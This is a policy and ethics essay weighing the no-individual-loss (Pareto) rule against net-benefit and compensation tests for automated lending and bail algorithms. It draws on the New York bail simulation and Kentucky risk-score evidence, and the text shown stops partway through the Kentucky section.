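# Should automated decision systems be required to make no individual worse off?

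## The no-individual-loss rule and the net-benefit test

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles a decision about a person that a human used to make. Lenders use such systems to approve credit, courts to inform bail decisions, and transplant services to rank patients. Institutions usually judge these systems by totals, such as the number of defaults or the years of life gained from a given number of organs. But totals can improve while some individuals get a worse decision than a human would have given them, and it is not obvious what those individuals are owed. One view is that an institution should adopt a system only if it leaves nobody worse off. Another is that the gains need only exceed the losses, though some versions also require compensation for the losers. Economists were already debating both standards in the 1930s in welfare economics, which ranks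 policies by their effects on people's well-being.

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an algorithm that predicts repayment more accurately. The algorithm refuses a business loan to a woman whom the officer at her branch would have accepted. Does this refusal count against the algorithm?

Accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the algorithm is accurate about something the bank cares about. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguish "merit", which is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict (repayment, reoffending), from the outcome that matters to the person affected by the decision (income, time in jail). An algorithm can predict merit better across the whole loan book while making this applicant's outcome worse. The usual fairness checks don't address her complaint either. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and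 Racial Inequality*, argues that most formal definitions of algorithmic fairness measure departures from the decision-maker's own objective. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly, and lent to exactly the people who would repay, would satisfy most of these definitions whatever happened to the people it turned away. Taking account of how the refusal affects her requires a standard based on her outcome.

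### The two standards in symbols

Write u_i(H) for the outcome of person i under the human process and u_i(A) for the same person's outcome under the algorithm. The no-individual-loss rule requires

u_i(A) ≥ u_i(H) for every person i.

Economists call a change that meets this condition, and leaves at least one person strictly better off, a Pareto improvement. The net-benefit test requires only that the differences add up to something positive:

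Σ_i [u_i(A) − u_i(H)] > 0.

The no-loss rule blocks the algorithm if refusing this one applicant leaves her worse off, whereas the net-benefit test adds her loss to everyone else's gains and losses. A borrower who would default may be better off without the loan, so it matters whether u_i stands for the decision itself or its consequences.

Computer scientists also use "Pareto" in a different sense. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), for example, looks for decision rules that are Pareto-optimal with respect to two objectives, the decision-maker's expected utility and a fairness score. A rule can be optimal in that sense and still deny loans to hundreds of people who used to get them.

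The no-loss rule has one technical advantage, which led economists to adopt it: it needs only each person's own ranking of the two outcomes, whereas a sum needs a common scale. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. He pointed out that any total requires weights, and that equal weights are just one possible choice. Kasy's answer is to choose the weights openly, typically giving more weight to people who start out worse off. This is reasonable, but it means accepting that the net-benefit test contains a moral judgement before anyone adds up the gains and losses.

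Some standards fall between the no-individual-loss rule and the net-benefit test. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, interpret the medical maxim "do no harm" to mean that killing a patient who would have lived without treatment should be weighted more heavily than failing to save one whom treatment would have saved. If each unit of loss counts λ times as much as a unit of gain, then λ = 1 gives the net-benefit test, and the standard approaches the no-individual-loss rule as λ grows without limit. Someone who finds both standards too extreme could choose a finite λ greater than 1.

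### Compensation and group averages

Hicks began with the strict standard that no permitted reorganisation may make any individual worse off. He saw that hardly any reform could meet it, because a change in economic policy moves prices, which helps one side of the market and hurts the other. So he redefined a permitted reorganisation as one that would *allow* the gainers to compensate the losers and still show a net advantage. This is hypothetical compensation, or the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. In the entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Allan Feldman recounts Nicholas Kaldor's example of Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Kaldor thought it was enough to show that the rest of the community could repay the landowners in full and remain better off. He considered whether anyone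 should actually repay them a political question.

If money measures every outcome and moves freely between people, hypothetical compensation and the net-benefit test coincide. When people's gains and losses sum to more than zero, a payment from the gainers could cover every loss and leave something over; otherwise, no such payment exists. The two tests no longer coincide when the outcome is a night in jail or a donated liver. Nobody can give back a night in jail, so someone must put a price on it before it can be repaid.

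Actual compensation means that the losers receive the payment, in money or in kind. If t_i is the payment to person i, the no-loss rule becomes u_i(A) + t_i ≥ u_i(H), with u_i measured in money. Such payments can turn a change that passes only the net-benefit test into one that nobody has reason to oppose. Hicks did not think compensation should always be paid, but its absence made him uneasy. He wrote that economic progress "has accumulated a roll of victims". He also insisted on counting the cost of the compensation itself, since raising the money usually does some damage. Vilfredo Pareto, after whom the potential version of the criterion is often named, was stricter. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that in an 1894 article he considered compensation relevant only if it was actually paid. Economists still dispute whether hypothetical compensation can justify an actual loss.

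A group-level guarantee is weaker than the no-loss rule. It promises only that the average of u_i(A) − u_i(H) is not negative in each defined group. Institutions find it attractive because averages are measurable, but an average can hide harm to individuals. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) discusses a much-debated numerical example by Mueller and Pearl, in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It saves 28% of the women and kills none, but it saves 49% of the men and kills 21% who would have survived untreated. The treatment therefore meets a guarantee by sex but breaks the no-loss rule for the men it kills. More generally, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action with the higher average can still harm a large share of people whenever its effect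 varies enough from person to person.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) provides a milder example. In this field experiment in selective college admissions, reviewers saw one of two models' scores for an applicant. The choice of score did not systematically sway decisions, and the experimenters detected no disparate impact across the demographic groups they observed. But they acknowledge a real consequence for individual applicants who happened to appear with the less favourable score. A group-level guarantee does not protect those applicants.

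### Whose loss, when, and compared with what

Both standards depend on who is included in "every person i", which cost-benefit analysts call the question of standing. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, list criminals and foreigners among the problematic cases. For automated decisions, the narrowest answer counts only the people the system decides about, such as loan applicants or defendants awaiting a bail hearing. A wider answer adds the lender, the taxpayer who pays for the jail, and the future victim of a released defendant.

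Counting more people affects the two standards differently. Under the no-loss rule, a system must leave each added person no worse off, so counting more people can rule out systems but never permit new ones. Under the net-benefit test, it can change the result in either direction. An algorithm that releases everyone the judge would have released, plus a few more, passes both tests if only defendants count. If potential victims also count, it almost certainly fails the no-loss rule, because someone will suffer a crime that detention would have prevented. Whether it passes the net-benefit test depends on how many such crimes there are.

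Whether the applicant is worse off also depends on whether the comparison uses her chances beforehand or the actual outcome. Suppose her chance of a loan was 50% under the officers and is 70% under the algorithm, but the algorithm refuses her when the officer on duty would have said yes. The algorithm improved her chances but left her worse off in the end. Hicks drew the same distinction between a planned optimum and a realised one, and thought policy could secure at most the planned one. Some defenders of automated systems argue that people's chances should count rather than the outcome, since chances are all anyone can assess when the system starts.

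Another practical reason to hesitate over after-the-fact loss is that often nobody can observe it. A patient gets the old treatment or the new one, never both. Scauda and colleagues stress that even a perfect randomised trial shows only how often each treatment works in a group, not whether the same patients would do well under both. If the old decision succeeds for a share p of a group and the new one for a larger share q, the share harmed by switching could be anywhere from zero to the smaller of p and 1 − q. In one of their illustrations, switching raises success from 55% to 95%, so it harms at most 5% of the group. In another, switching raises success from 15% to 65%, a larger average gain, but may harm up to 15%.

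The bound implies that if the old way sometimes worked and the new way sometimes fails, data on averages alone can never rule out harm. A strict no-loss rule would therefore block the change for every such group. Scauda and colleagues conclude that demanding zero harm from a population-wide intervention is often unrealistic. They instead maximise the average gain while capping the worst-case expected harm at a chosen level, but acknowledge that the cap protects no particular individual or subgroup. Lending is easier in one respect, because a bank can have an officer and the algorithm read the same file and record both answers. The bank can then see when the algorithm's decision is worse for the applicant, even if it cannot see the consequences.

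Recording the officer's answer raises a further difficulty, because officers may disagree. Suppose the branch has two officers, one who would accept the applicant and one who would refuse her, and files go to whoever is free. Her baseline could be defined in at least three ways, each with different implications.

- *The officer she would have drawn.* Once the algorithm decides, nobody may be able to say who that was.
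- *The average of the two.* She held half a loan, so to speak, and any refusal is a loss. An algorithm that gives firm answers could then satisfy the rule only by accepting everyone about whom the officers disagreed.
- *The more generous officer.* In that case the old process did not meet the standard either.

Even replacing the old process with itself can break the no-individual-loss rule. If an applicant's chance of acceptance is p, and the bank sends her file to a new officer drawn at random, the probability that she goes from acceptance to refusal is p(1 − p), or one in four when her chance is even. The rule would then forbid replacing human officers with other human officers, which its supporters presumably don't intend. This suggests that they need either a before-the-fact reading of the rule or a baseline that allows for chance. Scauda and colleagues include such a baseline in their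 framework, which allows the existing policy to be random, because they hold that harm is always relative to some reference policy.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study tools that give an expert a short list of possible answers and make the expert choose from it. They count it as harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the tool, for instance because the list omits the correct answer. Using real human predictions from two studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the most accurate design need not be the safest by this measure. The measure suits diagnosis, where the patient wants the expert to be right, but suits lending much less well, because an applicant may have received her loan only through an officer's mistake.

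That possibility suggests another kind of baseline, which is what the person was entitled to. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) objects to reading "first, do no harm" as ruling out any result worse than another treatment would have achieved. In practice, the test in medical ethics may instead be whether the doctor met a due standard of care. By analogy, an applicant who would have received a loan only because an officer was careless has lost something she wanted, but arguably nothing the bank owed her.

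### When the number of places is fixed

All of these choices leave some room to argue that nobody has lost, but there is almost none in the common situation where everyone wants one of a fixed number of identical places. Suppose there are k places both under the human process and under the algorithm that replaces it. If m people get a place under both, then k − m people lose a place and k − m people gain one. So if nobody loses a place, nobody gains one either, and the algorithm satisfies the no-loss rule only if it gives the places to exactly the same people as before.

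Suppose a bank has 100 applicants and money for 60 loans, and adopting an algorithm would send 12 of those loans to different applicants. Then 48 people get a loan either way, 28 get none either way, 12 gain and 12 lose. The no-individual-loss rule blocks the change, and would block it even if only one loan moved.

The lending algorithm does not obviously pass the net-benefit test either. If a loan is worth the same to everyone, the gains and losses among applicants cancel exactly. There is a net benefit only if the new borrowers value the loans more than the displaced ones did, or if someone other than the applicants gains. Suppose that 4 of the 12 displaced borrowers would have defaulted, that 1 of the 12 new ones does, and that each default costs the bank 6,000 dollars. The bank is then 18,000 dollars better off, and whether the algorithm passes depends on whether the test counts the bank's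 gain. The bank could use that gain to pay each displaced borrower 1,500 dollars. If the loan was worth 2,000 dollars to each of them, the new borrowers would have to contribute the rest, and it is hard to imagine a real loan agreement requiring that.

Judging the change before the outcomes are known does not help by itself. With k places, people's chances of getting one add up to k under either system, so if nobody's chance falls, nobody's can rise. The conclusion changes only if people judge the system without knowing their own characteristics, so that everyone's chance is k out of n, and have some other reason to prefer the algorithm.

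The result depends on its assumptions. If the bank makes 72 loans instead of 60, it can keep all the old borrowers and add the 12 new ones, though it will still make the four loans that default. If places differ and people rank them differently, swaps can benefit both sides. *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* (2026) cites a finding about deferred acceptance (a standard procedure for matching applicants to places such as school seats) that in large random markets there is very probably a reallocation that hurts no one and makes almost everyone better off. Under conditions the paper describes, however, such reallocations mean that someone could gain by misreporting their preferences.

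In *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) consider an algorithm that assigns refugees to locations with limited capacity so as to maximise the number who find work. They call it harmful to a pool of refugees if it would have produced less employment than the human placements did, so their definition concerns total employment rather than each person's outcome. Their remedy is to keep everyone who found work where they were and move only the others. Measured by employment, this leaves no individual worse off, since the only people moved are those who had not found work. But it requires knowing who found work, which a caseworker learns only after placement. For new arrivals, the researchers therefore train a model to approximate the remedy. Their simulations on synthetic data suggest that this makes harm less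 likely but does not rule it out.

### The case for a veto, and the case against

The best argument for the no-loss rule is that people are separate. Essential Scholars (2022) quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who denied that society is a being that can accept a sacrifice for its own greater good: "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." When the bank's total improves, the refused applicant still bears her loss, and the gain goes to other people. A veto ensures that nobody can use her in this way without her agreement.

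This argument supports a strong veto in some domains and perhaps none in others, depending on what the person affected had a right to. According to Pomona College's course notes on Nozick, his constraint prohibits aggression against another person. That plausibly covers jailing a defendant whom the judge would have freed, but it does not cover declining to lend someone money, at least on Nozick's own view of property, because the money is the bank's.

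One objection to the rule is that a veto protects whoever the old system happened to favour. Of the 24 people whose result changes in the loan example, 12 can block the algorithm and 12 cannot, and the only difference is that the officers favoured the first group. The officers may have had good reasons, or they may have preferred applicants who reminded them of themselves, but the veto is the same either way. Nor does it depend on need, so a wealthy applicant who loses a convenience has the same veto as a poor one who loses her livelihood. This objection is separate from status-quo bias, the preference for an arrangement merely because it exists, because someone without that bias could still apply the rule and get this result.

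Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, goes further and argues that a universal right of consent is logically unattainable. The loan case shows why one might think so, since either choice is imposed on people who did not consent to it. If the bank keeps its officers because 12 people object to the algorithm, it imposes the officers on 12 others who never agreed to them.

The economist James Buchanan, who based his theory of politics on unanimous agreement, accepted that reform must start from the "here and now" and win consent. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) raises a difficult case for him, in which the status quo already favours one group and a reform is meant to end that advantage. If every change needs agreement, the reformers would have to compensate the favoured group, which many people will see as paying someone to give up an advantage they should never have had.

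Buchanan's defenders have a plausible reply to the charge of privileging a minority. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* grants that the charge is serious, but holds that critics must then supply their own standard for judging the legitimacy of the status quo, one that does not depend on agreement. For the loan, the obvious standard is likelihood of repayment, but that is the bank's objective, and the refused applicant can fairly ask why it should determine what she is entitled to.

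## Bail in New York City: a simulated replacement of judges

In the United States, a judge decides, usually within two days of an arrest, whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge may release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions, or set bail, which is money the defendant must put up to be released. Most defendants with bail set spend at least some days in jail, even when the amount is a few hundred dollars, so researchers often simplify the decision to a choice between release and jail. Bail is a harder case for the net-benefit test than lending because a person made worse off by the new system loses their liberty.

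Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used historical data to simulate how New York City's results would have changed if an algorithm, rather than judges, had decided whom to jail or release. The algorithm was not used to decide any real cases.

### Predicting who would miss court

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, count 1,460,462 cases from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, of which 758,027 required a pretrial release decision. Kleinberg and colleagues used more than half a million of these to build a model that predicts whether a released defendant will fail to appear in court. The model uses information the judge also has on file, such as the current charge and prior record, but not race or ethnicity. The researchers chose failure to appear because,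 under New York law, judges were supposed to consider that risk and not the risk of a new crime.

The records show what a defendant did only if a judge released him. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have returned to court. Assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record is risky, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that was not in the file.

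Differences between judges partly solve this problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, report that the most lenient fifth of New York City judges have a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Within a given courtroom and shift, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

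Suppose that lenient judges jail 15 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges jail 25. The researchers can start with the 85 people whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all on record, and let the algorithm jail the 10 it ranks as riskiest. That brings the total jailed to 25, the same number as under the stricter judges. The algorithm chose better if fewer of the 75 people still free missed court than of the 75 whom the stricter judges released. The researchers don't have to guess at unseen outcomes, because the algorithm only adds people to those already in jail.

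A full replacement would also release some people whom the judges jailed, including some whom even lenient judges would have jailed. The researchers have to make assumptions about how risky these people are, so they give their results as ranges. At the same jailing rate, the algorithm would reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7%. With no increase in crime, it would reduce jailing by 18.5% to 41.9%. The upper figures come from assuming that jailed defendants are no riskier than released defendants with the same record, and the lower ones come from more pessimistic assumptions. Even the lower figures would be large for a change that gives the decision-maker no new information.

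"Crime" in these results mainly means failing to appear in court, which is what the model predicts. Other offences matter too, since a judge may have jailed someone for fear of violence, and an algorithm based only on missed court dates might have released that person. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 digest of the study for policymakers, reports that other crime falls by 11.1% when missed appearances fall by 24.7%.

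The gain comes from ranking defendants by risk more accurately than judges do. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that judges jailed about 10% of defendants whose risk was close to zero and released nearly half of those whose predictable risk was as high as four in five.

The judges may have had aims or information that the model lacked. Rambachan and Ludwig tested this possibility on the 25 busiest judges by checking whether any preferences, combined with any private information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. For at least 20% of these judges, no such combination could, and the typical mistake was to react too little to differences in risk. The test assumes that some facts, such as prior record, matter to a judge only as predictors of a missed court date. If a judge also jails people with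 long records because she thinks they deserve it, her values could be misclassified as an error. The judges who passed the test may still have had good reasons for release that the model missed.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a release rule which guaranteed that Black and Hispanic people made up no larger a share of those jailed than of all defendants. Missed appearances then fell by 23.0% instead of 24.7%, so the guarantee reduced the gain by only about 7%. But like any group-level guarantee, it does not protect a particular Black defendant whom the judge would have released.

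### Who loses among a thousand defendants

The published results are totals, so an invented example helps show the individuals behind them. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, and a released defendant fails by missing court or committing a crime before trial. If released, 500 of them would fail at a rate of 5% and the other 500 at a rate of 30%. The judges jail 100 people from the low-risk group and 160 from the high-risk group. Of the 400 low-risk defendants they release, 20 fail, and of the 340 high-risk defendants they release, 102 fail, for a total of 122 failures.

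An algorithm that can tell the groups apart would jail 260 people from the high-risk group and nobody from the other. Failures would fall by about 20%, to 97, which is within the published range. If we assume for simplicity that the 260 include the 160 high-risk people the judges jailed, the algorithm would release 100 low-risk people whom the judges jailed and jail 100 high-risk people whom the judges released. Because the number of jail beds is held constant, this is the fixed-quota result again.

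| Arrangement | Jailed | Newly released | Newly jailed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 260 | – | – | 122 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 260 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| One-way rule, releases only | 160 | 100 | 0 | 127 |
| Algorithm, same number of failures | 177 | 100 | 17 | 122 |

Of the 100 newly jailed people, about 30 would have failed if released. The other 70 would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, but nobody can identify them. They lose months of liberty, although their detention contributes nothing to the reduction in failures.

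The net-benefit test seems to favour this swap if jail harms everyone equally, since the same number of people are in jail and fewer defendants fail. Yang (2017) argues in *Toward an Optimal Bail System* that detaining people based on risk alone can produce socially suboptimal outcomes, because the harms and benefits of detention vary between defendants. If the newly jailed are mostly people with jobs and children at home, and the newly released are not, the added harm to defendants could outweigh the benefit of avoiding 25 failures. An algorithm that ranks people only by risk cannot account for these differences.

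### Letting the algorithm release but never jail

A one-way rule seems to protect the 100. The judge decides first, and the algorithm may overturn a decision to jail but never a decision to release. In the example, the 100 low-risk defendants are released and the jail population falls from 260 to 160. No defendant is worse off than under the judges, because nobody is newly jailed.

However, failures rise from 122 to 127, because 5 of the 100 released people fail. If those failures are crimes, they harm five victims who would otherwise have been spared. If the no-loss rule covers potential victims, it blocks the release of even one low-risk defendant unless her risk is exactly zero. The rule then prevents the entire achievable efficiency gain, and 100 people with a 5% risk stay in jail.

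A city that will not accept more failures has to jail some people it previously released. Releasing all 500 low-risk defendants produces 25 failures, which allows 97 in the high-risk group, or about 323 releases at a 30% failure rate. The other 177 high-risk defendants go to jail, including 17 who were previously released. Jailing still falls by about a third. Compared with the one-way rule, the city jails 17 more people to prevent about 5 failures, and about 12 of those 17 would not have failed.

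The choice looks less one-sided than the headline results suggest, because it depends on how serious the failures are. Jailing 17 people to prevent 5 missed court dates, which the court can often reschedule, seems hard to justify, but many people would accept it to prevent 5 serious assaults. The one-way rule is most attractive where failures are minor, and New York's legal focus on appearance in court gives some support for using it there.

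*Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, makes the more optimistic argument that algorithms could free a large share of prisoners, around four in five on high-end estimates, without increasing crime. Someone in jail cannot miss court by choice or rob a shop, so releasing people who pose any risk adds some failures before trial. The bail example shows that a claim like this, if it relies on releases alone, needs something else to offset those failures.

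One candidate is the effect of jail itself, since a person who loses a job or a home while in jail may be more likely to offend later. In the example, if jail raised each low-risk defendant's chance of a later offence by five percentage points, releasing the 100 would add some failures before trial but prevent an equal number of later offences. The one-way rule would then leave the combined total unchanged, but it still wouldn't satisfy a strict no-loss rule for potential victims, because it would harm some people now and spare different people later.

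### Was release an entitlement or luck?

The 100 newly jailed defendants can object that a judge would have released them. The strength of this objection depends on why the judge would have done so.

Ludwig and Mullainathan give reasons to think that luck played a large part. Besides the gap between lenient and strict judges, they cite evidence that the same judge decides differently from day to day. In Louisiana, sentences are about 6% longer after the state university's football team suffers an upset loss. Immigration judges are 7% less likely to rule for an applicant when it is ten degrees hotter outside. Neither example is about bail, but Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite evidence from Kleinberg and colleagues that New York's release decisions are inconsistent. They quote a judge who found it "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" that an offender's treatment should depend on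 which judge hears the case.

If chance alone determined who was released within each risk group, each high-risk defendant had a 68% chance of release and each low-risk defendant an 80% chance. As with the loan officers, a second random draw would make some defendants worse off, newly jailing about 189 of the 1,000 defendants. The algorithm that jails 260 would newly jail 100 if its choices overlapped fully with the judges', and about 177 if they overlapped only by chance. A court that objected to the algorithm because it jails people whom a judge would have released should therefore object at least as much to its own rota for assigning judges.

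This is a strong reply to anyone who claims a right to the particular judge they would have drawn, but a defendant who was owed only a fair chance of release can still object that his chance has fallen. Under the algorithm that keeps 260 people in jail, a high-risk defendant's chance of release drops from 68% to 48%. Under the one that holds failures constant, it drops only to about 65%. Both algorithms raise a low-risk defendant's chance from 80% to 100%. High-risk defendants are therefore worse off before a judge is assigned as well as after, and anyone with access to the scores can identify them.

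Someone who did not know their own risk group would have good reason to prefer either algorithm to the judges. Their overall chance of release would be 74% under both the judges and the algorithm that jails 260, with fewer crimes under the algorithm. Under the algorithm that jails 177, their chance of release would rise to about 82%. But defendants usually know whether they have a long record, and it is not clear why they should reason as if they didn't.

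Release may also have been a considered decision rather than luck. A judge may have released a high-risk defendant because his sister promised in court to bring him back. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that judges rely on much more information than algorithms have. This defendant has lost a decision that took account of his circumstances, which is more specific than a chance of release. If he has a claim, it is probably to a hearing at which someone can still consider his sister's promise, rather than to release itself.

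### Detention needs its own justification

A more basic weakness of the argument from luck is that it does not show that the state may jail the newly jailed, only that they had no special claim to a lenient judge. Unlike a bank that refuses a loan, a court that jails a defendant takes away liberty that was already his, so it owes him a justification that would hold even if no judge had ever considered releasing him.

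Mayson, writing in the Yale Law Journal, asks what statistical risk of future crime, if any, could justify short-term detention. She challenges the general assumption that defendants are a special case because the charges against them remove protections that other people have against preventive interference. Suppose a man with no arrests has a 30% chance of committing a crime in the next few months. Few people would let the state jail him for that. If an unproven charge makes no difference to how dangerous someone is, it is hard to see why the state should treat a defendant with the same risk differently.

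The comparison with the man in the street is weaker for missing court, because only a defendant has a court date to miss and a trial that the court has an interest in holding. Mayson's question is therefore a stronger objection to jailing people for predicted crime than for predicted absence. But even for absence, the court has to explain why a 30% risk is enough to jail someone, and why a milder measure, such as a location monitor, would not be enough.

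How much the baseline matters depends on whether a 30% risk justifies detention. If it does, the law could properly have detained the 340 high-risk defendants whom the judges released, and the 100 whom the algorithm newly jails have no grievance merely because a judge would have released them. If it does not, the algorithm wrongs those 100, but the judges had already wronged 160 others in the same way. In that case, the no-individual-loss rule would protect the 100 and leave the 160 in jail. Protecting the 100 is defensible, but the rule does so because a judge would have released them, which has little to do with why their detention is wrong.

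A lower average failure rate cannot provide the missing justification for jailing defendants above some level of risk. Once the city has decided that it may jail them, a lower rate is a reason to prefer one ranking of defendants over another. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation does not address whether the city may jail them, because it takes the existing system of detention as given.

### Does "pays for itself" mean that nobody loses?

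Ludwig and colleagues make the strongest economic case for algorithms of this kind. They use the marginal value of public funds, which divides the benefit to the people affected by a policy by its net cost to the government:

MVPF = ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC).

Here ΔW is what those people would be willing to pay for the policy's effects, ΔE is what the government spends on it, and ΔC is what the government saves. When a policy has benefits and saves more than it costs, economists call its MVPF infinite. Ludwig and colleagues call such a policy a "free lunch".

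In the simulation, an algorithm could reduce jailing in New York by about 40% without more failures. They assume that judges advised by the algorithm would achieve a quarter of that reduction. With 20,000 arraignments a year and half of the defendants detained, this means 1,000 fewer detentions a year. An average stay on Rikers Island, the city's main jail complex, lasts 115 days and costs about 1,500 dollars a day. Most of that cost remains when one inmate leaves, so they count only 20% of it, or 34,500 dollars per stay. The city would therefore save 34.5 million dollars a year. Building and deploying the algorithm would cost about 4 million dollars, so the savings would exceed the cost even if the city had to rebuild it every year. The people spared jail would also gain 3,200 dollars each in liberty and earnings, or 3.2 million dollars a year in total.

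The figures are rough, but the algorithm would still pay for itself unless the estimated savings were nearly nine times too high. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that algorithms deserve more research and careful evaluation, but they don't argue that governments should adopt such algorithms everywhere on this basis.

"Pays for itself" describes the government's budget, however, and the benefit in the numerator is a sum across people. Ludwig and colleagues count the public and the defendants who go home instead of to jail. They argue that the public's benefit should be at least zero in every population subgroup, because failures do not rise. They do not separately count defendants who go to jail instead of home. Yet the simulation from which they take the 40% reduces jailing by re-ranking defendants, which can jail people whom the judges would have released.

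A net fall in detentions may include people who are newly jailed. In the example, holding failures at 122 means releasing 100 people and newly jailing 17, a net fall of 83. If New York's changes had the same proportions, 1,000 fewer detentions would consist of about 1,205 people released and 205 newly jailed. If a stay in jail costs each defendant 3,200 dollars, the net benefit to defendants would still be 3.2 million dollars. The calculation may therefore be a sound application of the net-benefit test, but it doesn't establish that nobody is made worse off.

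Replacing judges can also leave some members of the public worse off, even if the number of failures stays constant, because the released low-risk defendants will not harm the same people the newly jailed high-risk defendants would have harmed.

New York adopted an updated assessment in 2019, built with the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research centre that Ludwig runs. Judges receive its recommendations but still make the decisions. ideas42 (2021), the behavioural-science organisation that helped design its interface, lists three aims: to maintain the city's high court appearance rates, to use detention less where possible, and to reduce racial and other disparities. So the designers chose to use the gain mostly to release more defendants rather than to reduce missed court appearances. On recent data, the previous assessment, used since 2003, recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants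 and 41.1% of white defendants. The new one recommends it for 83.9% and 83.5%, respectively.

Even with increases this large, the percentages cannot confirm that the new assessment is close to a one-way rule. By the bound from the previous section, anywhere from zero to about 16% of either group could have lost a recommendation for release. The city could find out by running both assessments on the same files and counting the defendants whom only the old one recommends for release. It could also guarantee that nobody loses a recommendation by always using the more lenient of the two, though the failure rate would probably rise somewhat. Evidence from Kentucky and Virginia addresses the separate question of what judges do with such recommendations.

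The city's savings look large enough to compensate the people who lose, both hypothetically and in practice. In the example with constant failures, 83 fewer stays in jail would save about 2.9 million dollars at Ludwig and colleagues' figure. Paying 3,200 dollars to each of the 17 newly jailed people would cost about 54,000 dollars. The city would not know who the 17 were once the algorithm had replaced the judges, but it could pay all 177 people in jail instead, and the savings would cover about 16,000 dollars each.

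The price is doubtful because about 2,200 of the 3,200 dollars comes from an estimate by Abrams and Rohlfs of what defendants in Philadelphia would pay to avoid jail, scaled up for inflation and for the longer stays on Rikers Island. What a defendant would pay depends on how much money he has, and many have very little. Compensation should instead reflect what he would accept to spend 115 days in jail, which could easily be ten times as much, or more than any sum the city would offer. The city would also save the money for compensation only if it jailed fewer people. If it kept 260 people in jail and used the whole gain to reduce failures, it would save nothing on jail and would have to find the money for the 100 newly jailed people elsewhere.

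## Bail and sentencing in Kentucky and Virginia: risk scores in real courts

In the New York simulation, the algorithm made every decision. Real courts that use risk scores almost always give the score to a judge, who is free to disregard it, so its effects depend on how judges respond. Kentucky and Virginia have used such scores long enough for economists to compare defendants' outcomes before and after their adoption, and the results are much less impressive than the simulation's.

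### From a checklist to a judge's decision

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky used risk scores in bail decisions between 2011 and 2013. After an arrest, a court employee known as a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Most were about criminal history, such as earlier missed court dates, and a few were about the current charge or whether the defendant had a verified address. The answers added up to a score from 0 to 24. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within a day the officer telephoned a judge and could report the risk level but not the score. The judge then decided on bail in a few minutes.

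In June 2011, a new state law began requiring the officer to mention the risk level during the call, which had been optional. The law also recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

On paper this was close to a one-way rule, since the recommendation could push a judge only towards leniency. It was also ambitious, because about 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, while judges had been sparing only 32% of defendants from money bail. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. The checklist ranked defendants by risk but did not determine the cut-off, and the legislature chose one that favoured release.

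### Less money bail, but few more releases

Megan Stevenson, who first evaluated the Kentucky law, used data on more than a million criminal cases to compare outcomes after June 2011 with the trend before it. Judges changed how they set bail, but the release rate rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges went back to their old habits. Meanwhile, more defendants missed court and more were arrested for new crimes before trial. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation.

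Bail decisions can change a lot without much effect on release, because a defendant who would have paid bail is released either way. The rise in missed court dates and arrests is harder to reconcile with the simulation's prediction of more releases without more failures. In Kentucky, releases rose slightly and failures also rose, which is roughly what one would expect if judges had become more lenient without an algorithm.

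Comparing bail decisions before and after the law could mislead, however, because the law ran to about 150 pages and also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. People accused of those offences may have dropped out of the bail data, leaving a more serious mix of cases. Albright therefore excludes the affected offences and uses high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation, as a comparison group. In about 131,000 cases, judges became roughly 50% more likely to spare low- and moderate-risk defendants from money bail, relative to that group.

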